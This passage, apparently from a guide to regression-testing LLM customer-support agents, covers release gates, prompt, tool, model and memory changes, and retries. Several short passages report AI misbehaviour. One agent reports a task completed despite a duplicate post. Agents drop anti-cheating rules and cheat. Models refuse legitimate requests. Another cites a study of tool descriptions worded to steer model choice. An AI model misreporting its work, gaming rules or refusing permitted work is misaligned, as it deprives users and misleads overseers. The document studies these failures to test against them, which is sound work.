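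AgentAssay also uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which checks the evidence after every trial and stops as soon as it is strong enough. Suppose the shop wants to distinguish a pass rate of 90% from one of 80%, with a 5% risk of failing a good agent and a 10% risk of passing a bad one. The test keeps a running total, the logarithm of how much better 80% explains the results than 90% does:

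1. Each pass adds $\ln(0.80/0.90) = -0.12$.
2. Each failure adds $\ln(0.20/0.10) = +0.69$.
3. If the total falls to $\ln(0.10/0.95) = -2.25$, the agent passes.
4. If it rises to $\ln(0.90/0.05) = 2.89$, the agent fails.

Twenty passes in a row are enough to pass the agent, and five failures in a row to fail it. On average the test takes about 54 trials whether the true pass rate is 90% or 80%, compared with about 100 for a fixed-length test. Bhardwaj gives 34 for the 80% rate, but the paper's formula gives 54. The tasks must be in random order, because almost any agent would pass if the test started with a run of easy ones.

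Checking an ordinary test repeatedly and stopping when it looks significant raises the risk of a false alarm, to about 14% for five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level. Newer methods allow a team to stop whenever it likes. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) describes tests built from e-values, which are measures of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no real effect. The team multiplies them as data arrive and can reject the assumption of no effect at the 5% level once the product reaches 20. But in Kotawala's analysis of MMLU-Pro, this kind of test needed about 2.15 times as many questions as a single test of fixed size.

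Bhardwaj tried AgentAssay on five models and three kinds of agent, in 7,605 trials that cost $227. In the main comparison, sequential testing stopped after 22 trials instead of 100. However, every trial in that comparison passed, so each test ended after 22 passes in a row. An agent that sometimes fails would usually need more trials.

The other main result is that a "behavioural fingerprint" detected 86% of changes while pass-or-fail testing detected none. The fingerprint summarises each trajectory in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool and the length of its answer, and a statistical test compares their averages between versions. But the pass rate never fell, so pass-or-fail testing had no regression to find. The result shows that fingerprints can detect changes in behaviour, but those changes may be harmless. For example, if the support agent began to look up each order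 twice, its fingerprint would change but its customers would be no worse off.

Some of the figures also conflict. Bhardwaj gives the power of the fingerprint test as 86% in one place and 79% in another. Bhardwaj also reports 94% power for the full system with no new trials, but acknowledges elsewhere that recordings of an old version can't reveal a regression in a new one. Most of the models used little more than 100 tokens per trial, far fewer than a typical agent uses. This is a single-author technical report, and its tests with deliberately introduced regressions were still in preparation. The three verdicts and Wald's test rest on established statistics, but other teams need to confirm the claimed savings and detection rates.

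### A release gate for the shop

A release gate turns these results into a decision, and the team should write its rules before seeing any scores. *What to Admit and How to Present* (2026), a study of how agents should use stored memories, set the criteria for one of its methods this way. To succeed, the method had to reduce harm by at least 10 points without lowering accuracy by more than 3. With the noise levels assumed above, the shop could use the following gate for its 200-task regression suite.

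| Rule | Trials of each version | The release stops if |
|---|---|---|
| Must-pass tasks | 15 separate tasks, ten trials each (new version only) | Any trial fails |
| Average | 200 tasks, five trials each | The data can't rule out a fall of 3 points |
| Slices | The same trials, in ten slices of 20 tasks | A slice falls significantly after correction, which takes about 10 points |

**Must-pass tasks** cover failures that are unacceptable however high the average score is, such as paying a customer who failed the identity check. Because a single failure blocks the release, the list has to be short and the agent has to be almost perfect on it already. With 150 trials per release, 14% of releases will be blocked if the agent fails once in 1,000 trials, and 78% if it fails once in 100. A person should read every failed trajectory before anyone overrides a block, because the cause may be a faulty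 scorer or a crashed machine.

The **average** rule is the non-inferiority test. Its margin is a business decision. On a representative sample of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations, a 3-point drop would mean 300 more failures a month. A drop on a suite of past incidents can't be converted into monthly failures this way, so the shop has to judge how much it would mind old failures coming back. If the result is undecided after five trials per task, the shop runs five more and tests again. To keep the total risk at 5%, it uses a 2.5% level for both tests, replacing 1.645 with 1.96 in the formula. An unchanged version then has about a 72% chance of passing the first test and about a 95% chance of passing overall. If the result is still undecided, a named person decides, much as AgentAssay sends inconclusive results to manual review.

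**Slices** need a different rule because they are small. With 100 trials per version, the standard error for a slice is about 3.7 points. If the shop required proof that no slice had fallen by 10 points, an unchanged version would pass all ten tests only about one time in five. It is more practical to block a release only when there is strong evidence that a slice has got worse. Ten tests at the 5% level would still raise at least one false alarm 40% of the time, so the team uses the Holm correction. They sort the ten p-values and compare the smallest with $0.05/10$, the next with $0.05/9$ and so on, stopping at the first that isn't small enough. The measured drop in the worst slice then has to be about 10 points to stop a release. The gate would almost certainly catch a change that broke every gift-card refund, but a slice's true drop has to be about 13 points for the gate to catch it four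 times out of five.

Every further measure adds a comparison to the correction, but some are worth including. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) describes a five-part gate for an application with several cooperating agents. A measure of evidence coverage was the best signal of severe regressions, and the paper recommends combining content checks with latency and routing checks. This is a case study of one application, so the choice of measures may not carry over to others. *Callability Is Not Operability* (2026), which tests different ways of presenting tools to agents, limits the number of comparisons to correct for by naming seven main ones in advance. It applies Holm's correction to those and treats the rest as secondary.

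The gate can still miss a slow decline. A version that is 1 point worse than the last will usually pass, and ten such releases in a row would lower the score by 10 points. The shop should therefore compare each candidate with both the production version and a fixed older one, such as the best release of the past year. It has to rerun the older version under current test conditions rather than reuse its stored scores.

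The full gate takes 2,150 trials, or 4,150 if the average needs a second round. That is affordable for short support conversations, but at the $5 to $15 per run that Bhardwaj assumes for complex agents, even 2,150 trials would cost about $11,000 to $32,000. The shop can save the full gate for release candidates and run each task once after smaller changes. Running each task once has an 80% chance of detecting a drop of about 7 points, enough to catch a broken tool or a badly garbled prompt.

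## Testing changes to prompts, tools and models

A release gate shows whether a candidate is worse than the version it would replace, but not which edit made it worse. If the shop rewrites its prompt, renames a parameter and swaps the model in the same week, and the pass rate falls by 6 points, someone has to undo the changes one by one to find the cause. Testing each change separately takes less work. The rest of the agent configuration, the simulated customer, the scorers and the starting data should stay fixed.

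### Prompts

An instruction can affect conversations its author didn't consider, because the model generates every token from the whole prompt. Suppose customers complain about long exchanges, and the shop adds the line "Resolve the customer's problem in a single reply whenever you can." The agent then handles questions about delivery dates better. But the identity check requires it to ask Dana for her postcode, which takes an extra reply. The agent now sometimes declines the refund without asking, or calls `verify_identity` with a postcode it made up.

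Tasks are most at risk when the right behaviour conflicts with the new line. Here, those are all the tasks where the agent should ask a question, refuse, or pass the case to a person. The team should still run the rest of the suite, because side effects are hard to foresee.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* measured such side effects on two small open-weight models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. It used three suites of 30 cases each: extracting data as strict JSON, answering questions from supplied documents with citations, and following instructions about format and refusals. Each model ran every case once with each of five prompts, at temperature 0. The table shows how many of the 30 cases passed in each of the first two suites.

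| Prompt | Llama 3: extraction | Llama 3: documents | Qwen 2.5: extraction | Qwen 2.5: documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | 19 | 4 | 26 |
| Baseline plus a short line about following instructions | 0 | 19 | 4 | 24 |
| Baseline plus generic rules after the user's request | 2 | 22 | 22 | 9 |
| Baseline plus a full "improved" system prompt | 28 | 16 | 30 | 16 |
| Baseline plus guidance worded to avoid conflicts | 29 | 16 | 25 | 21 |

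The generic rules helped Qwen with extraction but badly hurt its answers from documents, so a team that ran only the extraction suite would have shipped them. Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large to be chance. The rules had no such effect on Llama, whose fall from 19 to 16 could easily be chance. The scorer for the document suite checked only for citation markers and expected words, so some of Qwen's failures may be correct answers without a citation. The models are far weaker than current ones, and one person wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks.

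Small edits can matter in full agents too. Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), in *CASPER*, ran a coding agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified before and after a real edit by the agent's developers. The developers had renamed the command for submitting a solution, told the agent to finish all reading, editing and testing before submitting, and ruled out any further work afterwards. The share of tasks solved fell from 56.4% to 50.6%. This drop is probably more than noise, given the variation between runs that other researchers have measured on the same tasks. But the result can't show which of the three changes caused it.

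To find out, a team can remove the new lines one at a time, a method called ablation. If the shop's new prompt adds five lines and breaks some tasks, the steps are:

1. Choose ten tasks that got worse and ten that didn't.
2. Run the old prompt, the full new prompt, and five versions that each leave out one new line. With five fresh trials per task, each version gets 100 trials, or 700 in all.
3. Look for a line whose removal restores the pass rate. If the full new prompt passes 60% of trials and the version without line 3 passes 88%, line 3 is the main suspect. A gap of 5 points would mean little, because the standard error of the difference is about 6 points.
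4. Add the suspect line alone to the old prompt. If the harm appears, that line is enough to cause it. If it doesn't, the line does harm only in combination with others, as Anthropic's word limit did.

The fresh trials of the full new prompt are essential because the team picked the ten tasks after they had just failed, and some of those failures were due to chance and won't recur on a rerun. Without these trials for comparison, removing any line from the prompt would seem to help.

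The method can also miss a cause. If two of the new lines both discourage questions, removing either one leaves the other in place, so none of the five removals appears to help. Adding each line separately to the old prompt shows which ones discourage questions. For a long prompt, removing whole paragraphs first and then searching within the one responsible takes fewer trials.

When reading the trajectories, it helps to compare how often a step occurs across many trials, because two runs of the same prompt soon diverge in wording and a single pair is weak evidence. For the single-reply instruction, it is useful to count how often the agent asks for the postcode and how often the postcode it passes to `verify_identity` appears anywhere in the conversation.

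### Tools

Anthropic's advice on writing tools for agents covers tool names, descriptions, the information tools return and the length of their responses separately. Each can change while the tool's function stays the same, and each causes different failures.

| What changed | What can break | Tasks to run | What to read in the trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description | The agent uses the tool too often, too rarely or instead of another | Pairs of cases where the tool is right and wrong | Which tool the agent called, and what it had checked first |
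| Parameter names, units or allowed values | The service rejects the call, or accepts a wrong value | Partial refunds, and prices that include cents | Every argument, compared with the order |
| Return format | The agent reads the wrong field or misses a fact | Orders with several items, and deliveries close to the 30-day limit | Whether the next step fits the returned data |
| Error message | The agent gives up, repeats a hopeless call or pays twice | A temporary fault, a permanent refusal, and a timeout after payment | The step after the error, and what the agent tells the customer |

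When testing a change to one tool, the prompt and the other tools should stay fixed, including the order of the tool definitions. The harness also needs to return responses that match the new version of the tool. Recordings made before the change contain the old format, so replaying them wouldn't test how the agent handles the new one.

A description affects the agent's decisions most directly. Suppose the shop finds its agent slow to offer refunds and rewords the description of `issue_refund`.

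- Old: "Issues a refund for an order. Call only after `verify_identity` has confirmed the customer and the order meets the refund policy."
- New: "Resolves problems with an order by refunding the customer. Use whenever a customer is unhappy with a purchase."

The new text is friendlier, but it drops both conditions and allows refunds in more cases. Suppose 160 of the 200 tasks should end in a refund and 40 should not, and every failure among those 40 is a wrongly paid refund.

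| Tasks passed | Old description | New description |
|---|---|---|
| Refund due (160) | 144 | 150 |
| No refund due (40) | 38 | 32 |
| All (200) | 182 | 182 |

The pass rate stays at 91% while wrong payments rise from two to eight. This increase is visible only in the separate results for the 40 tasks.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, measured how strongly a tool's description can influence whether a model chooses it. For each of 258 requests that needed one tool, they added a copy of that tool that differed only in its description and a number at the end of its name. They then added a sentence to one description that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and said to call it whenever possible. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. They ran each request with the tools in both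 orders because position also affected the choice. When the two descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 used the first tool correctly in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

Since the two tools did the same thing, neither choice was wrong, and the share of requests handled correctly hardly changed. The experiment shows that wording can determine which of two equivalent tools a model picks, but not how often a model would pick a plainly unsuitable one. It also used GPT-4.1, which is now an old model. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found a similar preference among servers with equivalent functions. Servers whose descriptions met its quality standard had a 72% chance of being selected, against a baseline of 20%.

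A newer experiment seems to show the opposite. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) changed one part of the interface at a time and ran the small model Qwen3.5-9B on 300 dialogues. Adding outdated examples or marketing language to the descriptions lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, and renaming or reordering parameters lowered it by 0.7. Their four runs of the unchanged interface differed from each other by up to 1 point, so these drops could be noise. Adding one tool with an overlapping description lowered accuracy by 4.7 points.

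The two results are compatible because the model in Chattopadhyay and colleagues' dialogues originally had only one tool available, so a new description couldn't steer it towards a different one. The shop's agent has three tools, so rewording a description could change which one it picks. Rewording therefore needs the most attention when tools overlap, and adding a tool means rerunning tasks that involve similar tools. If the shop adds `issue_store_credit`, it should rerun the refund tasks even though `issue_refund` hasn't changed. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (2026) likewise warns that methods which optimise each description separately do worse as the number of available tools grows.

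A simple validator can catch some interface faults. In the dialogues, 22 calls that had been correct before the changes broke, and the validator flagged 20 of them as invalid or incomplete. In a second test, it flagged all 45 such calls. The shop can run this kind of check on every call before running longer trials. But the validator would pass a refund to a customer who doesn't qualify, because the call itself is valid.

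Changing a tool's units is more dangerous than changing a name because it may not cause an error. If `issue_refund` starts to expect cents, an agent that still sends 42 will refund Dana 42 cents. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested 400 queries on equivalent tools with altered interfaces. Unit conversion was the hardest change and a new set of allowed values the easiest. The paper's remedy reduced malformed calls by about 9 percentage points but wrong values by less than 1. To test a pure change of name, the harness can reject the old name with an error, as *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) did. This exposes an agent that relies on memorised names.

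An evaluation suite should include tasks that trigger error messages, because most ordinary tasks never do. In *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a tool returned a temporary error that a retry could have resolved. Five of the six open-weight models retried in at most 37% of cases, and one of those five never did. For payments, retrying when the agent shouldn't is the worse mistake. If `issue_refund` times out after sending the money, the agent should look up the order before trying again. The paper also compares the same feedback delivered as a tool result, as a note from the surrounding software and as a new user message. A team that changes where its error text appears should therefore test that change, even if the wording stays the same.

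### Models

Of the 27 companies that Lu and colleagues surveyed, 17 (63%) had low confidence that their updates were improvements, and seven had high confidence. Only three had structured test sets with automated scoring. All 27 had links to one start-up accelerator, and 23 others it invited didn't reply, so the results may not hold for companies in general. The question also combined model updates with prompt changes, so the 63% doesn't measure confidence in new models alone.

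Testing a new model is difficult partly because the team has tuned its prompt to the old one. The shop's prompt may repeat "Never refund without an identity check" four times because the old model often failed to follow it. A model that follows instructions more literally might verify Dana's identity again before every tool call. The software around the model also affects the score. In the tests by Lu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 64.4 out of 100 in Claude Code and 53.5 in OpenAI's Codex.

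The shop should therefore test a new model in two stages. First, it runs the new model with the old prompt and tools to measure the effect of changing only the model. Then it adapts the prompt using the open tasks and compares the new configuration with the old one on the hidden tasks. If the adapted prompt also improves the old model's results, the gain comes from the prompt, and the shop can get it without switching models.

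Trajectories are worth comparing even when the pass rate holds, including the number of tool calls, repeated questions, the format of anything another program reads, and refusals. The new model may refuse legitimate requests, for example by declining to discuss an address for privacy reasons, or grant requests that the old one refused. The paired tasks from earlier sections, with one case to accept and one to decline, test for both.

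*Test Before You Deploy* found several format changes across seven Claude models. On structured-output tasks, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra metadata. When a prompt left out some data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while three other models returned empty JSON on security grounds. The paper therefore proposes a gate with a separate threshold for each kind of risk, such as a 95% pass rate for database code and 100% for valid formatting.

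The evidence is slight. The researchers wrote 25 prompts, entered them by hand in Claude's web interface and ran each three to five times. Sonnet 4 wrote the SQL function that passed all its tests one day and failed the safe-encoding test the next. Sonnet 4.5 was stable on both days.

Reasoning settings can also hide a change. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of which was subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone, even when three-quarters of the training data was harmful. Without reasoning, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If the shop turns reasoning down at busy times, it should test the new model at both settings.

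### Provider changes under an unchanged name

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites a 2026 study by Kirgis and others that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. By the second test, the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

These changes are harder to test than the team's own because the old version may no longer exist. The team then can't compare the two versions side by side and needs results recorded before the change. The shop could run 30 fixed tasks every night on its unchanged production configuration, then compare each week's 210 trials with the 840 from the previous four weeks. If the agent normally passes 95%, a test at the 5% significance level has about an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point drop within a week, and raises two or three false alarms a year.

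Before blaming the provider, the team should rule out its own machines and scorers. If it uses an LLM judge, it can have the judge rescore a batch of stored trajectories. A clear shift in their scores means the judge has changed. Pinning a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, avoids much of this work until the provider retires that version.

### When the average rises and some tasks break

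A pass rate shows only the net effect of a change. In one upgrade that Muse and colleagues examined, the number of solved tasks rose from 357 to 384 out of 500. The upgraded agent could have solved 27 new tasks and lost none, or solved 60 new tasks and failed 33 that it used to solve. In the second case, the upgrade would be a step back for anyone who relied on the agent for those 33 tasks.

Muse and colleagues divided the 500 tasks into small slices and counted those with more failures after each change.

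| Change | Solved before | Solved after | Slices with more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Prompt: text commands replaced by tool calls | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |
| Prompt: new submission rules | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |

Even the change that raised the score by almost 25 points left a fifth of the slices with more failures. The counts overstate the lasting damage because one extra failure was enough to label a slice as regressed, and most slices held fewer than ten tasks. The method also formed slices whose tasks had all passed or all failed in the old version's run, and a slice with a perfect score can only stay level or get worse. In a slice of eight tasks that each have a 95% chance of passing, a rerun of the same agent will show at least one failure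 34% of the time. Rerunning the old version would have shown how many of these slices regressed by chance.

The shop faces the same ambiguity with single tasks. It should list every task that went from pass to fail, rerun each several times with both versions, and read the trajectories of those that keep failing. The person who owns the refund policy can then decide whether the losses are acceptable, since that can't be determined from an average score.

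### Choosing tasks when a full run costs too much

CASPER is a method for finding the affected slices without running every task on the new version. It starts with a full run of the old version and calculates ten measurements from each trajectory, such as the share of steps spent on testing and how far the agent's edits concentrated on one file. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines candidate groupings and keeps the best, then forms slices of 5 to 19 tasks with similar measurements and mostly the same result.

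After a change, the team runs one to four tasks from each slice on the new version. A classifier trained on earlier changes predicts whether each slice has regressed, improved or stayed the same, using the change in its failure rate and the share of its tasks that the team ran. Predicted regressions come first in the list of slices to investigate, ordered by the estimated shift in their chance of success. The team can work down the list until its budget runs out.

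Muse and colleagues scored each ranking by how early the regressed slices appeared. Across the four changes, CASPER scored 8% to 34% better than a random order with one task per slice, and 37% to 46% better with four. But running four tasks from each of the 52 slices takes 208 trials, or 42% of the full suite, compared with 52 trials for one task per slice.

These figures are probably optimistic, because they come from the best of 12 variants for each change, chosen after the results were known. For the upgrade from Sonnet to Opus, with three tasks per slice, the worst variant did worse than a random order. The researchers also balanced the test data so that half the slices had regressed, and they tested only coding agents. CASPER might be worth the effort for a suite with thousands of expensive tasks and a record of past changes to learn from.

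For 200 short conversations, a simpler selection is enough: two tasks from each of the ten slices, plus up to 15 that use whatever changed. The first group covers every slice, whereas 15 tasks drawn at random would miss a given slice about one time in five. Because the second group favours tasks that the change is likely to affect, the combined pass rate doesn't estimate the pass rate on the whole suite.

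### A schedule of runs

The shop can combine these tests as follows.

| Run | When | Contents | Trials | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | Every code change | Call validation, the 15 must-pass tasks and the selection of up to 35 above, once each | About 50 | A broken tool or a badly garbled prompt |
| Full | Any change to a prompt or tool definition | All 200 tasks, once with each version | 400 | An average drop of about 7 points |
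| Pre-release | Every release candidate and every new model | The full release gate, then the hidden tasks | 2,150 or more | Smaller average drops, and large drops in one slice |
| Nightly check | Every night, with no change by the team | 30 fixed tasks on the production version | 30 | Changes by the model's provider |

A new model goes straight to the pre-release run because it can affect every conversation. A reworded tool description needs the full run even if only one sentence changed, and wrong payments should be reported separately. If a quick run fails, the developer should repeat the failed tasks before changing anything, because with only one trial per task, the failure could be due to chance rather than a fault in the agent.

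## Testing changes to memory and orchestration

The kettle task tests little of a memory policy, because the agent starts every trial with no stored notes, long history or earlier session to resume. If a new rule for storing customers' details lost half of them, the agent could still pass all 200 tasks, because none requires a detail from an earlier conversation.

Longer tasks don't necessarily reveal the effects of a memory change. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied compaction, which replaces a long conversation history with a summary. They gave coding agents tasks that take hours, such as rebuilding a program from its documentation, and triggered compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, OpenAI's models had their history summarized 15 to 28 times per run. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 and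 GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every threshold. Only the older GPT-5.3-Codex clearly did worse, falling from about 0.60 to 0.38 on a test of reproducing research papers.

Salle and colleagues argue that scores held up because the goal never changed and the agents could reread their work from files. Rules that existed only in the conversation were more likely to be lost. Of the three rules against cheating in the program-rebuilding tasks, the first summary left out 0.92 on average, and the tenth left out 1.93. In 44 real coding sessions, summaries dropped 6% of users' instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone. The experiments show that an agent can lose a rule while its score stays the same. They don't show that losing a rule causes an agent to break it, because they used few tasks, with two runs each, and cheating began before the first summary.

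Memory also gets less reliable as an agent is used. In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) simulated 50 sessions with an assistant and asked the same questions about the user at several points. One system stored every message and searched for relevant ones. With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, its accuracy fell from 99% at session 8 to 62% at session 50, although the facts were still in the store and hadn't changed. Similar facts about other people had crowded them out of the search results. A test that stopped at session 8 would have missed this decline.

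### Writing, retrieval, summarising and deletion

A memory policy can fail in each of its four operations.

| Operation | Example of a failure | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | Dana sends a gift to her sister, and the agent stores the sister's address as Dana's | Compare the store after the session with a list of facts it should and shouldn't contain |
| Retrieval | The store holds Dana's new address, but a search returns the old one | Add similar entries, then set a task that needs the right one |
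| Summarising | A summary omits that Dana failed the identity check | State a fact early, force a summary, and check a later action that depends on it |
| Deletion | The agent deletes the old address but keeps a note that Dana lives near the shop | Correct a fact, then set a task that depends on a conclusion drawn from it |

Writing errors can spread. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, tested agents that store finished tasks as examples for later ones. The agents worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks under four storage rules, with these success rates:

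| What the agent stores | Health-record questions | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the initial examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every finished task | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Tasks that a language model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Tasks that match a known answer closely enough | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new. They tended to copy the results of similar past tasks, including the mistakes, and then stored the copies. The best rule for deciding what to store needs correct answers to check against, which aren't available in production. The experiments used GPT-4o-mini, an old model, so the ranking of the rules is more informative than the percentages.

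The effect of deletion also depended on the quality of the scorer. Xiong and colleagues deleted examples that had led to poor results. Accuracy on network attacks rose from 63.3% to 67.7% when they scored the results with the answer key, but fell from 60.7% to 53.1% when they used a language model. A team that changes the scorer used by its memory policy should therefore test this as a change to memory.

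Conclusions an agent has drawn from a fact can still cause errors after the fact is deleted. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly when the researchers corrected a fact but left an outdated conclusion in memory. Removing the conclusion raised this to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the outdated content lowered accuracy, not the extra text.

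Retrieval tests also need to check more than the top search result. *StaleBench* (2026) compared two set-ups that returned the same top result for every query. Their answer scores still differed by at least 29.5 points when the prompt didn't show dates, because the other results differed.

Another, simpler way to shorten a history is to replace old tool outputs with a placeholder and keep the agent's reasoning and actions. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) found that this method solved as many bug-fixing tasks as summarising did, at lower cost. In the shop, however, it would hide an old `verify_identity` result, which a good summary would keep. The summarising test in the table applies to both methods.

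### An address change over six sessions

Suppose the shop refunds customers by cheque when their card has expired, and `issue_refund` then needs a postal address. The agent can't edit customer accounts, so when a customer mentions a new address, the agent can store it only in its memory. Dana's order records show her old address, 14 Hill Road. The full test is a sequence of six conversations.

| Session | What Dana does | What it adds to the test |
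|---|---|---|
| 1 | Says she has moved to 8 Mill Lane and wants all post sent there | The fact to store |
| 2 | Asks whether a toaster is in stock | An ordinary, unrelated conversation |
| 3 | Sends a gift to her sister at 3 Oak Street | A similar fact that could cause confusion |
| 4 | Spends a long time finding the fault in a lamp | Enough text to trigger a summary |
| 5 | Asks about an old order, whose record shows 14 Hill Road | A reminder of the outdated address |
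| 6 | Reports the cracked kettle and asks for a cheque | A task that needs the new address |

The harness keeps the agent's memory between sessions, moves the date forward each time and resets everything only after session 6. Dana's messages in the first five sessions follow a fixed script, so every version of the agent receives the same facts. In session 6, a language model plays Dana and gives her address only if asked. Both of her addresses have the same postcode, so she can still pass the identity check.

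To pass, the agent must verify Dana's identity and then issue one refund of $42 for order 5521, by cheque mailed to 8 Mill Lane. The scorer also records whether the agent asked for the address. Asking is safe, but it means the memory didn't help, so the team should report three results separately: the right address from memory, the right address after asking, and a wrong address.

Dana doesn't mention her move in session 6, which makes the task harder than a direct question about her address. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark implies that an earlier fact is no longer true. In one, a user who lives in Seattle mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. When the two remarks concerned the same fact, Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the change in 92% of cases if asked directly, but acted on it in only 71% of requests that depended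 on it without mentioning it. When a request assumed that the old fact was still true, the model corrected the assumption in only 30% of cases. The shop could add a version of session 1 in which Dana only hints at her move.

If the agent uses the wrong address, the team needs to know which operation failed. Zhu and colleagues do this by running the same final task in three ways:

1. The agent uses its memory as usual. Call the success rate $a_1$.
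2. The search returns every relevant entry from the agent's own store, including outdated and confusing ones. Call the success rate $a_2$.
3. The agent receives the relevant messages from the original conversations instead. Call the success rate $a_3$.

The differences give

$$\text{retrieval error} = a_2-a_1, \qquad \text{writing error} = a_3-a_2, \qquad \text{use error} = 1-a_3 .$$

If the three rates are 60%, 85% and 95%, retrieval accounts for 25 points of failure, writing for 10 and use for 5, so the shop should improve the search first. In this calculation, facts lost in summaries or deletions count as writing errors. The use error is at least 5 points, because the third run removes the clutter that the agent normally has to read through.

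### Comparing the old and new policies

One sequence isn't enough to compare two policies. The shop could write 40 sequences with different facts and run both policies on each, starting from three different memory stores.

- An empty store represents a new customer.
- An aged store is a copy of what the old policy built up over, say, 50 earlier sessions. The new policy will inherit a store like this on release day.
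- A partly wrong store is an aged store with deliberate errors, such as swapped addresses. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) used corruption rates of 10% and 30%, which would be reasonable here too. If the store contradicts an order record, the right response may be to ask the customer.

Testing a change on a memory store built up over many sessions can reveal damage that a test starting with an empty store would miss. At session 30, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model that maintained the memory and compared the result with a run that kept the original model. The swap made little difference in systems that store messages or extracted facts. In one system that repeatedly rewrites its memory, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with the newer Haiku 5.5 left the share of early facts still in the store 64 percentage points lower by session 50 than without the swap. The newer model lost more facts when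 it rewrote the notes, so a team that upgrades the model behind such a memory should test the upgrade on existing stores.

The comparison takes 240 runs of six conversations each, or 1,440 conversations. The team can save money by copying the memory store after session 5 and repeating only session 6, but these repeats aren't independent. If the agent failed to save the address in session 1, every repeat will start without it. With one run per sequence and the paired variance of 0.17 from the shop's earlier comparison, the team can reliably detect only drops of about 16 points or more with 40 sequences. The comparison would catch a policy that often fails to save addresses, but not a slightly worse search.

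Sessions 1 and 6 alone may be enough for quick checks during development. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) uses only the relevant sessions during development and the full history of 50 sessions, about 150,000 tokens, for its main test. The short version can't show whether other conversations keep the agent from using the fact. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026) suggests other behaviours to test, such as applying an instruction only where it belongs and rejecting a stored lesson that later evidence has disproved.

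### Routing, limits and effort

Orchestration changes can alter an agent's cost, speed or number of actions without changing its success rate. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) point out in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that an agent can fail by retrying endlessly or handing over to a person too late, even when each output looks plausible.

| Change | Possible failure | Tasks to run |
|---|---|---|
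| Routing | A message with two requests reaches an agent that can handle only one | Mixed and ambiguous messages, each labelled with the correct route |
| Sub-agents | One agent fails to tell the next that the identity check failed | Tasks in which one agent needs a fact that another found |
| Retries | The software repeats a payment | Faults before, during and after the payment |
| Step limits | The agent stops after paying but before telling the customer | The tasks that need the most tool calls |
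| Effort settings | Low effort skips a policy check, or high effort exceeds the time limit | Easy and hard tasks under production time limits |

Every comparison should report cost, latency and duplicated actions alongside the success rate. Suppose higher reasoning effort raises the shop's success rate from 90% to 92% and the cost per trial from $0.20 to $0.34. In 100 trials, the shop pays $14 more for two extra successes, or $7 each. A failed refund may cost more than that in staff time. But if the slowest 5% of conversations now last more than 110 seconds instead of 40, they are close to a two-minute cut-off, and timeouts on a busy day could erase some of the gains.

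Stored trajectories can give an early estimate of how a step limit would affect the success rate. If 4% of successful trials used more than 12 tool calls, a limit of 12 would probably lose about 4% of the successes. Retry and limit rules are ordinary code, so the team can also test them with scripted model responses, as *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* recommends. For example, a script that requests the same tool forever shows whether the limit works.

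### A retry that pays twice

A duplicate refund can happen without any mistake by the model:

1. The agent calls `issue_refund` for $42 on order 5521.
2. The payment service sends the money, but its reply takes 12 seconds.
3. The orchestration code gives up after 10 seconds and repeats the call.
4. The payment service treats the second call as a new request and sends another $42.
5. The agent receives one confirmation and tells Dana that $42 is on its way.

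The closing message looks correct, but the refunds table has two rows and the shop has paid $84. If one payment in 2,000 times out this way, 1,000 payments have a 61% chance of including no such timeout. The harness should therefore cause the fault deliberately, by recording the refund and then withholding the reply. It should also simulate a request that fails before payment, where a retry is correct, and one that goes through only after a delay.

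An agent that checks before retrying can still create a duplicate if its first request takes effect late. In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts before publishing again, but the first post went live late, leaving two copies. The agent reported the task as completed. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra published only one copy under the same type of fault.

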